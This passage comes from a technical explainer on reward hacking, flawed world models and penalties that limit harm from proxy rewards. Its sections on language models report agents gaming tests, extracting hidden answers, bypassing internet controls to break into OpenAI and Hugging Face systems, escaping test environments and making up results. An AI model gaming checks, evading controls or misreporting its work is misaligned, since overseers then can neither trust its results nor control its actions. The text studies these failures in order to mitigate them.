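Each detector did well on some tasks but performed close to chance on at least one. In the pandemic task, the detector that used the average was slightly worse than chance, while the one that used the range was right 88 per cent of the time. A designer would not know in advance which to use. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of a harmful and an acceptable policy, so ranking one more pair correctly would add almost 5 percentage points.

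Distance from a trusted policy is also an unreliable sign of harm because a policy may differ by being better. The tests left out ambiguous policies, which would have been harder to classify. Pan and colleagues add that an agent trained to avoid a detector's alarms might learn to fool the detector.

### What later work changed

Later researchers took up the finding that a correlated proxy can do harm, but they judge harm differently from Pan and colleagues, who look for a fall in true return as agents become more capable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) follows Laidlaw and colleagues in comparing the optimised policy with a base policy. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 6, a small network 9 and a large one 7. Pan and colleagues would count the drop from 9 to 7 as a failure, but under the later definition neither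 result counts as reward hacking, since both networks do better than the base policy.

The link between capability and reward hacking has partial support from experiments on language models, where researchers can also examine an agent's written reasoning.

### Language models trained against tests

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code. In coding tasks, the true reward depends on whether the program works on every valid input, and the proxy is the share of tests it passes. The model starts training without information about how the grader works, but it can learn this by submitting programs and receiving grades.

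OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown vulnerability in the testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied the code into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it asked whether this was allowed before going ahead. OpenAI says that most reward hacks are much simpler, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that hacks have become more complex as models have improved.

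A company's account of one episode does not give a rate, but Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured rates in a controlled experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, on 3,200 programming problems. The proxy was an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A model could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program early, or changing the tests' configuration. A complete set of tests measured the true reward, but the model never received its results during training. The model saw only the problem statements and was not told about the weaknesses.

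The pass rate on the proxy tests climbed to 86 per cent. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near training step 100, then fell to 12 per cent. Karwowski and colleagues derived the same rise and fall from the geometry of visit counts. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of submissions were hacks, which Beigi and colleagues define as programs that score at least 80 per cent on the proxy tests and less than 10 per cent on the complete ones.

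Before hacking replaced genuine solutions, a growing number of programs passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete tests. These programs solved part of the problem without using any of the three tricks, so a designer who looked only for tricks would have missed the first part of the decline.

Larger Qwen models ended with higher hack rates, rising from 8 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. Models from two other families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had rates similar to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The increase with size fits the earlier finding that capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, though three sizes in one environment are not enough to establish a general threshold.

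### Learning to predict the grader

Beigi and colleagues wanted to know what the model learned before it began to hack. At each stage of training, they showed it the same set of finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether it could pass the tests without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and human checkers agreed with the scores about 92 per cent of the time.

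| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| The model can assess whether a program is correct | 27 |
| It can predict what the tests will accept | 47 |
| It can explain how a program passes without solving the problem | 103 |
| Hacks make up at least a quarter of submissions | 164 |

The answers helped predict later behaviour. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time but did well on all three questions had an average hack rate of 37 per cent twenty steps later. Versions that already hacked 15 to 30 per cent of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25 per cent. A low hack rate could therefore make a model look safer than it was.

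The model's reasoning also changed during training. When asked to sort a list, it wrote an ordinary sorting program at step 20. At step 40 it returned the object that compares as equal to anything, and argued that this was correct. By step 140 it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Over a fixed set of hacks, the share the model defended as correct fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11 to 74 per cent.

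One weakness of the method is that the questions mention a limited set of tests and a possible way round them, which may prompt the model to produce ideas it would not have produced while writing code. The questions stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain why the scores rose. However, a high score shows only that the model can explain a trick when asked, and it may not plan to use one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score in this comparison, but its hack rate was 48 per cent, lower than that of other models trained to follow instructions.

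Beigi and colleagues tested whether this knowledge contributes to hacking by removing the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a grader fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Ordinary failures also became more common, so the change did not simply turn hacks into correct programs.

The researchers then changed the reward without telling the model, when 40 per cent of its submissions were hacks. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to the third, and within 60 steps it was exploiting it in 49 to 61 per cent of submissions, depending on which weakness was left. When they instead rewarded the model on the complete tests, hacking fell to 3 per cent, but its answers to the three questions hardly changed, so it had retained what it had learned about the grader. After 80 steps of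 this training they restored the flawed tests, and hacks again reached a quarter of submissions within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Beigi and colleagues also tested the model on questions unrelated to coding. Versions that did better on the three questions about programs gave more misaligned answers to these questions. But both numbers rose during training, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

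The hack rates come from an experiment in which the researchers chose the grader's three weaknesses in advance. The rates could be very different for a grader whose weaknesses are fewer or harder to find.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

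METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

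| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester leaves out the cheating runs. The time horizon could therefore be shorter than, longer than or equal to the length of these tasks, respectively. Leaving out the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

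METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The usual rule can underrate a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it did not do.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its training, so the results do not show that a flawed training reward taught the model to cheat. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

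### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that its models had never solved. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. The agents' motives are less certain, because investigators had to infer them from messages and written reasoning. OpenAI says that trying to look up solutions was a primary driver, while METR concludes that the agents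 mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Many agents already had a correct answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced related forms of cheating in a run that contributed to the main model involved, and says this may have made the behaviour more likely. Neither investigation proves that link. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

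### Why there is no failure rate

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. We can't calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing the number of runs in which one could have happened.

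The controlled studies measured how often agents hacked their rewards, but only for rewards that researchers had made flawed on purpose. They show that reward hacking happens when the proxy differs from the intended reward in situations the agent can reach through its actions, and the agent is capable enough or trains for long enough to find them. How often these conditions all hold in ordinary use is unknown.

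A fall in the number of detected incidents would also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less visibly, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

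## What happens when the reward and the model are both wrong?

An agent that maximises a proxy reward in a learned model has both errors at once. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward error is e and the model error is d. By the simulation lemma, the agent's estimate of any policy's value is then off by at most He + dH(H − 1)/2. As with either error alone, it can lose at most twice this amount, or

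2He + dH(H − 1)

of the true return.

More data about the environment reduces only the second term. The table assumes ten decisions and a reward error of 0.05, and each row requires about 100 times as much data as the row above it.

| Model error d | Reward term | Model term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

When d is below 2e/(H − 1), about 0.011 here, the reward term is the larger of the two, and even unlimited data would cut the bound by less than half.

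A designer who fits the reward to human judgements can shrink both terms, but each needs its own data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that learns its transition model from a fixed dataset and its reward from people's choices between pairs of episodes. Its bound on the loss is also the sum of a model term and a reward term. Quadrupling the number of recorded transitions halves the model term, but the reward term shrinks only when people compare more pairs of episodes. The result assumes that the agent's set of candidate rewards includes the true one, and that people's choices follow a known formula based on the difference in true return between the two episodes.

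### When a better model makes the robot worse

The joint bound shrinks whenever either error shrinks, but the actual loss can grow. Suppose the cleaning robot's transition model is a neural network trained on logs in which the robot never emptied its bin, so the data don't determine what the network predicts for emptying. Let q be the probability the network gives to the floor becoming dirty when the robot empties the bin. The true probability is 1, and the rest of the model is right.

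When the room is clean and two decisions are left, emptying the bin is worth −0.1 + 0.9q under the proxy and waiting is worth 0, so the robot empties its bin only if q is above 1/9.

| Learned q | Plan | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Tidy | 0.999 | 2.889 |
| Above 1/9 | Empties the bin | 1.719 | 1.899 |

If the network estimates q as 0.1, both the reward and the model are badly wrong, yet the owner loses nothing. A robot that estimates q by counting would correct the model's error after one trial, and this correction would raise its proxy return but lower its true return. The correction would also reduce the joint bound from 11.4 to 6, but both values are too large to guarantee anything because the largest possible return is 3.

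Two errors that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Suppose the designer raises the penalty for emptying the bin to 0.95, which is enough to keep the robot tidy when it has three decisions and the right model. If the robot has succeeded in all ten of its attempts at cleaning, which happens in 35 per cent of cases, it expects to earn 1 from each attempt instead of 0.9. Emptying the bin then looks worth 0.05 more than waiting, so the robot does it, and its true return is again 1.899. With the same faulty model and the true reward, it would have stayed tidy.

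A designer who tests a proxy on an agent with a poor model may therefore see good behaviour that disappears as the model improves, or bad behaviour that more data would fix. The designer has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

Some designers make the errors cancel on purpose, as with MOPO's penalty, which changes the reward to offset errors in the model.

### States that exist only in the model

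A learned model can also produce states that never occur in the real environment, which a designer who wrote the reward for real states did not consider. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point. A hit adds 10 points, or 20 for a bullseye, and makes the target explode.

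The agent's model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. The patch is too small to include everything that matters when a bullet reaches a target, so the model predicts a malformed explosion. A handwritten rule that checks for correctly drawn explosions gives this image a reward of 0, so hitting the target doesn't increase the reward predicted during planning. Yet the rule is correct for every image the game can show, so e = 0 over all real states.

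Talvitie bounds the damage by running the same actions in the game and in the model side by side. Let s be the real state at step t and z the model's state. The error in the estimated value of an action is on average at most

Σ g^(t−1) × the average of |R(s,a) − r(z,a)|,

where the sum runs over the steps of the simulated run. The formula compares only rewards, so the model's images can be wrong as long as the rewards match. Suppose the ship hits a bullseye on the fifth step and g = 0.9. The handwritten rule contributes an error of 20 × 0.9⁴ = 13.1. A reward function that gives 20 points for the malformed explosion contributes none.

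The usual bound counts the largest possible reward as error whenever the model produces a wrong state, and Talvitie proves that the new bound is never looser. The proof requires a deterministic environment and simulated runs whose actions are chosen independently of the state, for example at random.

An experiment on Shooter compared three reward functions:

- the handwritten rule
- a function fitted to real images
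- a function fitted to the model's own images, each labelled with the reward that the real game gave at the same step

The planner scored each action using 50 random simulated runs of 20 steps. When the patches were too small, planning failed with the handwritten rule, even though the model had been trained on its own simulated images to make its runs more stable. Planning also did poorly with the function fitted to real images, but with the function fitted to the model's images, it did about as well as planning with a perfect model. In a version with moving bullseyes, which the model could not track, both fitted functions again beat the handwritten rule.

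This remedy needs a real environment that provides the reward at every step. If the environment provides a proxy instead, the agent learns to extend that proxy, including all its flaws, to imagined states. The fitted function is also specific to one model's mistakes, so the agent has to refit it as the model changes.

### Exploring where nobody has checked the reward

Designers usually check a proxy on ordinary behaviour. Suppose a machine normally takes a certain action in a certain state once in 10,000 steps. A designer who checks 1,000 recorded steps has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. An optimistic learner such as UCBVI will try the action early, because its exploration bonuses are largest for the state-action pairs with the least data. Those tend to be the pairs whose reward nobody has checked.

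This is an argument, not an experimental result. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that online learning needs a reward that agrees with the true one globally, because the agent explores. Its experiments covered only agents trained on fixed datasets, so they did not test this claim. Exploration could also help a designer who monitors training, because it may expose a flaw in the proxy early.

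### Comparing rewards when the model may change

Two rewards can rank policies the same way under one transition model and differently under another. Suppose the robot's designer tunes the proxy in a simulator where the bin is usually empty, so that emptying it dirties the floor only one time in ten. The task starts in a dirty room and never ends, with g = 0.9.

In this simulator the proxy is perfect. It deducts 0.1 for emptying the bin, which is also the probability that emptying it makes the room dirty, so on average the proxy gives 1 whenever the room becomes clean and −1 whenever it becomes dirty. A clean room at the end of step t adds g^t to the discounted total and the next step subtracts g^(t+1), leaving (1 − g) × g^t, whereas the true reward gives g^t. Every policy's proxy value is therefore exactly a tenth of its true value.

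| Policy | Proxy value, simulator | True value, simulator | Proxy value, real room | True value, real room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 0.99 | 9.89 | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| Always cleans, always empties the bin | 0.90 | 9.00 | 4.52 | 4.97 |

In the real room, the same two rewards disagree about which policy is best.

*STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that compare rewards without training a policy on each. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly. Each distance is defined for one transition model and one discount factor, as the notation in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows. A designer who measured the distance in the simulator would get 0 for the robot's proxy.

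In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted a way to compare rewards that still holds when the environment changes, since the same reward may lead to very different behaviour in a slightly different environment. Their distance, EPIC, first removes the effect of potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then measures their correlation c over a set of transitions and computes √((1 − c)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, even under different transition models.

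To do this, EPIC has to evaluate rewards on transitions between arbitrary states, including transitions that are impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Real data contains no such transitions, so a reward network fitted to it gives close to arbitrary outputs on them. Their alternative, DARD, draws next states from a transition model, which keeps it near transitions that can happen.

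"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tested two reward distances, DARD and EPIC, on a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. A policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. DARD is therefore the more useful measure if the physics will stay the same, but EPIC's larger distance is a fair warning if the physics might change.

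An experiment on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, compared rewards that networks had learned by two methods. The distances in the table use data from random actions. A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4.

| How the network learned the reward | DARD distance | EPIC distance | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reward values | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| From preferences between episodes | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

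EPIC places the worse reward closer to the true one. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, but a difference of 0.014 is little indication that the return will fall by more than half.

Errors in the transition model also affect DARD. With a learned model and data from an expert policy, the distance for the preference-based reward fell from 0.251 to 0.210, so model error made a bad reward look better. Wulfe and colleagues attributed this to rewards that were very sensitive to small errors in the predicted states.

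### Models that serve only one reward

A model with limited capacity cannot predict everything, so some methods train it to predict only what planning needs. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if a step of dynamic programming gives the same result in both, for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A model that is value equivalent to the environment can ignore anything that does not affect those values. Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of MuZero, a program that plans in a learned model to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that value-equivalent models can outperform models of the same capacity trained in the usual way.

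A value-equivalent model can safely leave out details only while the reward stays the same. Suppose the cleaning robot has a soft brush and a hard brush. Both work 90 per cent of the time, but the hard one scratches the floor whenever it succeeds. The reward counts only clean steps, so a model that predicts no scratches is value equivalent to the true one. Its model error d is 0.9, yet it still leads to perfect plans for this reward.

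The designer then notices the scratches and subtracts 0.5 for every step on a scratched floor. With g = 0.9, this lowers the true value of a scratched floor by 5 and that of using the hard brush by 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. The old model still predicts no scratches, so the planner never counts the new penalty and the robot has no reason to change brushes. MuZero avoids this problem in chess because the rules for winning never change.

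A model trained without any reward does not have this weakness. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) proves a bound that holds for every reward between 0 and 1. An agent that plans perfectly in the model loses at most 4g/(1 − g)² times the model's average error, measured under the policy that encounters the most error. With g = 0.9 the factor is 360, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires an average error below 0.003. The bound also assumes that the model's internal description of a state keeps everything relevant to any later reward, so it would not cover a model that had discarded the scratches.

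### When wrong rewards did little harm

Li and colleagues found that an agent can do well even when its reward is completely wrong. They took recorded data from Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward fast without falling, and replaced the reward at every step with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained policies on each version with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm for fixed datasets. These policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and better than direct imitation of it. In some cases they beat policies trained on the true reward.

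The explanation is pessimism, which gives a policy a high score only if it stays within the data over the long run. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. Hopper's recorded episodes end when the robot falls, so a robot must stay upright to stay within the data.

For example, suppose g = 0.99 and the reversed reward is −0.5 for every step of hopping. The algorithm assigns the lowest possible reward, −1 per step, to anything outside the data. Hopping forever then gives a total discounted reward of −50. Falling after 20 steps gives −90.9, made up of −9.1 for the hopping and −81.8 for the unknown steps that follow. The robot therefore keeps hopping, even though the reward for every step is negative.

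This works only if the algorithm does not know that a fall ends the episode. If it did, falling would be worth −9.1, and the robot would fall at once. Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of such episodes from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they trained on wrong rewards. (Walker2d is a two-legged robot that can also fall.)

Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The data cover everything that the best policy does.
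- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The data have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that nearly maximises the wrong reward while staying within the data is also nearly optimal for the true reward.

The policy's loss then becomes small as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. Logs from a tidy cleaning robot meet the third condition for any reward, because only the tidy policy stays within the logged data. If the owner adds a few recordings of bin-emptying for variety, the condition fails for the proxy reward.

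Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The results on the D4RL locomotion datasets follow the theory fairly closely.

| Dataset | Feature of the data | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d, middling policy | Longer episodes have higher returns | The two provably pessimistic algorithms generally did well |
| Half Cheetah, expert policy | Recorded behaviour is nearly optimal | All five algorithms reached expert level |
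| Hopper and Walker2d, mixture of policies | Many ways to stay within the data | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| Half Cheetah, other policies | All episodes are equally long | In most cases, at best as good as imitation |

The experiments also included 15 robot-arm tasks, in which failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. Whatever the reward, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally succeeded about as often as imitation or more often. Other algorithms were less reliable. CQL, which is popular with practitioners, failed almost completely on Walker2d when the rewards were wrong.

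These results complicate the usual advice to collect varied data. Wide coverage can let an agent with the right reward learn a better policy, but it also gives an agent with the wrong reward more ways to fail. The results also make D4RL scores harder to interpret, since an algorithm can do well on some of the benchmark's datasets without using the reward.

This protection comes from how the data were collected. If the recorded behaviour is biased against what the designer wants, even training with the correct reward may not produce the desired behaviour, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a new reward cannot easily remove social biases. Their proofs cover MOPO and MOReL, which plan in a learned model, but their experiments included no such method. They therefore did not test whether the survival instinct is as strong when a neural network also has to predict the transitions.

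### Turning one failure into the other

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a single theorem about value functions to show that model exploitation and reward hacking are both inevitable. The theorem compares two value functions, which may differ in the reward, the transition model or both. Reversals, where the two functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, are therefore just as hard to avoid when both the reward and the model are wrong.

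The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy A is better in the true model and policy B is better in the learned one. Keep the true model, and define a new reward for each state and action as

B's visit count − A's visit count.

Under the new reward, B's value exceeds A's by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always positive. A has the higher value under the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable.

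The robot with the faulty dirt sensor is an example because its model wrongly ranks the idle policy above the restless one. The table gives the reward that the proof constructs and both policies' discounted visit counts in the true model.

| State and action | Restless | Idle | Constructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, cleaning | 5.29 | 0.55 | −4.74 |
| Dirty, waiting | 0 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| Clean, emptying the bin | 4.24 | 0 | −4.24 |
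| Clean, waiting | 0.47 | 4.48 | 4.00 |

With this reward, the idle policy's value is 81.2 higher than the restless policy's. But no designer would reward a robot for waiting in the dirt and penalise it for cleaning. The construction also reproduces the learned model's mistake for only one pair of policies. Under the constructed reward, the idle policy scores higher than the tidy one, 40.0 to 30.4, although the tidy policy ranks first under the learned model. A method that guards against plausible flaws in a handwritten reward may therefore do nothing about errors in a model.

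The reverse construction is not always possible. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and one policy always presses the left button while the other always presses the right. The true reward is 1 for each press of the left button and the proxy is 1 for each press of the right, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state, so under a given reward each policy earns the same total in every transition model, and no error in the model could reverse their order.

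## Which methods limit the harm from a flawed reward?

The methods below are for a designer who knows that her proxy reward may be wrong but not where, so she cannot correct it. Each method restrains the agent, which lowers its performance when the proxy is right.

### A lower bound on the true return

A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy can fail once the agent leaves the states which that policy usually visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly it can fail. Their bound uses visit shares, which are discounted visit counts divided by the effective horizon so that they add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence between a new policy and the base policy is

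χ² = Σ (new share − base share)² / base share,

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. If c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √χ²) / c.

Each gain is the change in average reward per step from the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtracting c times the true reward from the proxy then leaves a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visit shares can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain is therefore at most c × true gain + √(1 − c²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

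The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². With χ² = 1 and the largest possible proxy gain, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.5 standard deviations if c = 0.8, but only 0.10 if c = 0.2. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The agent cannot compute its true gain, so it maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². In the theorem, this multiple is √(1 − c²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Staying with the base policy gives a bound of zero, so an agent that finds the maximum never does worse than the base policy, though it may not do better. For every c between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an MDP in which some policy beats the base policy under both rewards, but no policy has a bound above zero.

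The cleaning robot is in this position. If its base is the lazy policy, with g = 0.9 and c = 0.19, no change of policy raises the proxy by enough to offset the penalty, so the robot stays lazy. Its true value is then 7.56, compared with 4.97 if it optimises the proxy freely and 9.89 if it is tidy. But the result depends on the designer's estimate of c. If she wrongly believes that c is 0.9, the penalty shrinks by more than half, and the robot switches completely to emptying its bin whenever the room is clean.

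A designer who fits her reward to data can estimate c from the mean squared error under the base policy. If that error is at most 10 per cent of the true reward's variance, c is at least 0.9. To estimate c for a handwritten proxy, she needs true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

### Why the penalty compares visit counts

Developers who train language models with RLHF usually penalise the KL divergence between the new and old policies' action probabilities. This penalty is easy to compute, but over a long task a small change in action probabilities can greatly change which states the agent reaches.

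If a machine leaves a safe state with probability 1 per cent at each step and can never return, it spends about half its discounted time outside that state when g = 0.99. Raising the probability to 2 per cent increases this to about two thirds, although the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities in the safe state is only 0.004. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator for diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step likewise pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

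For any correlation below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, and any strength of penalty on action probabilities, there is provably an MDP in which some policy improves the penalised proxy but lowers the true return. The proof covers penalties based on KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family.

For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical, because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next. This may be why the usual penalty works well for such chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

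The choice of chi-squared over KL matters most for rare behaviour. The difference shows in how much a single state-action pair adds to each divergence when it makes up 10 per cent of the new policy's visits.

| Base policy's share of visits | Added to KL | Added to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.46 | 9.8 |
| 0.001% | 0.92 | 1,000 |

When the base policy's share is 100 times smaller, the KL term only doubles, while the chi-squared term grows about a hundredfold.

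### Heavy-tailed reward errors

An agent can exploit this weakness of KL if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty but are no more useful than the base model.

For example, suppose an answer from the base model has a reward error of at least t with probability 1/t³, and answers with large errors are no more useful than any others. Errors of a million or more then occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy that gives such answers once in 1,000 raises its average reward by at least 1,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.03. With errors of ten billion, a policy that gives them once in 100,000 answers gains 100,000 at a KL divergence of 0.0006. Continuing this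 pattern with larger and larger errors makes the gain grow without limit while the KL penalty approaches zero.

If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.03 could raise its average error by at most about 0.25. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed errors like these, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the designer relaxes the KL penalty.

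The chi-squared penalty prevents this trick, since √χ² is a million for the policy that gains 1,000. However, the bound the penalty is based on requires rewards with a finite standard deviation, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

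### Results with a visit-count penalty

In most environments nobody can compute visit shares exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), estimates their ratios as it trains:

1. It records episodes from the current policy and from the base policy.
2. It trains a network to tell which of the two policies a state-action pair came from. The network's confidence gives an estimate of the ratio of the two visit shares.
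3. It subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward that grows with this ratio.
4. It improves the policy on the reduced reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and returns to the first step.

They tested it on a chatbot, a small grid world and three of Pan and colleagues' environments. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. In the blood glucose environment, they swapped Pan and colleagues' true and proxy rewards, making patient health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. For the chatbot, they used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of the true reward and one with 70 million as the proxy.

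Most of the base policies imitated existing behaviour, such as that of a model of human driving or a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true return across five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on action probabilities | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
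| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The visit-count penalty beat the base policy on every task. It closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and blood glucose tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. The usual KL penalty also prevented the worst failures, but it barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic task and didn't improve on it in the blood glucose task.

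Chi-squared was not always better than KL. When the penalty compared only visits to states, not actions, KL scored slightly better in the pandemic environment (−10.24, against −10.68 for chi-squared). In the traffic environment, this KL penalty had a good median score, but its results varied enormously between runs.

These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true return in each environment. A designer who cannot observe the true return has to choose the strength another way, and may choose badly.

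### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues, whose paper came out in April 2026, start from the same assumption and ask for the best guarantee it allows. They consider every reward that has correlation c with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to maximise its return under the worst of them. After rescaling, the worst-case gain has an exact formula:

c × proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

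The formula has a geometric explanation. Any reward in the set is c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times a part uncorrelated with it. The agent's change in visit shares combines a part that raises the proxy, whose length is the proxy gain, with a part that leaves the proxy unchanged, whose length is √(χ² − proxy gain²). The worst reward's uncorrelated part points in the opposite direction to this second part.

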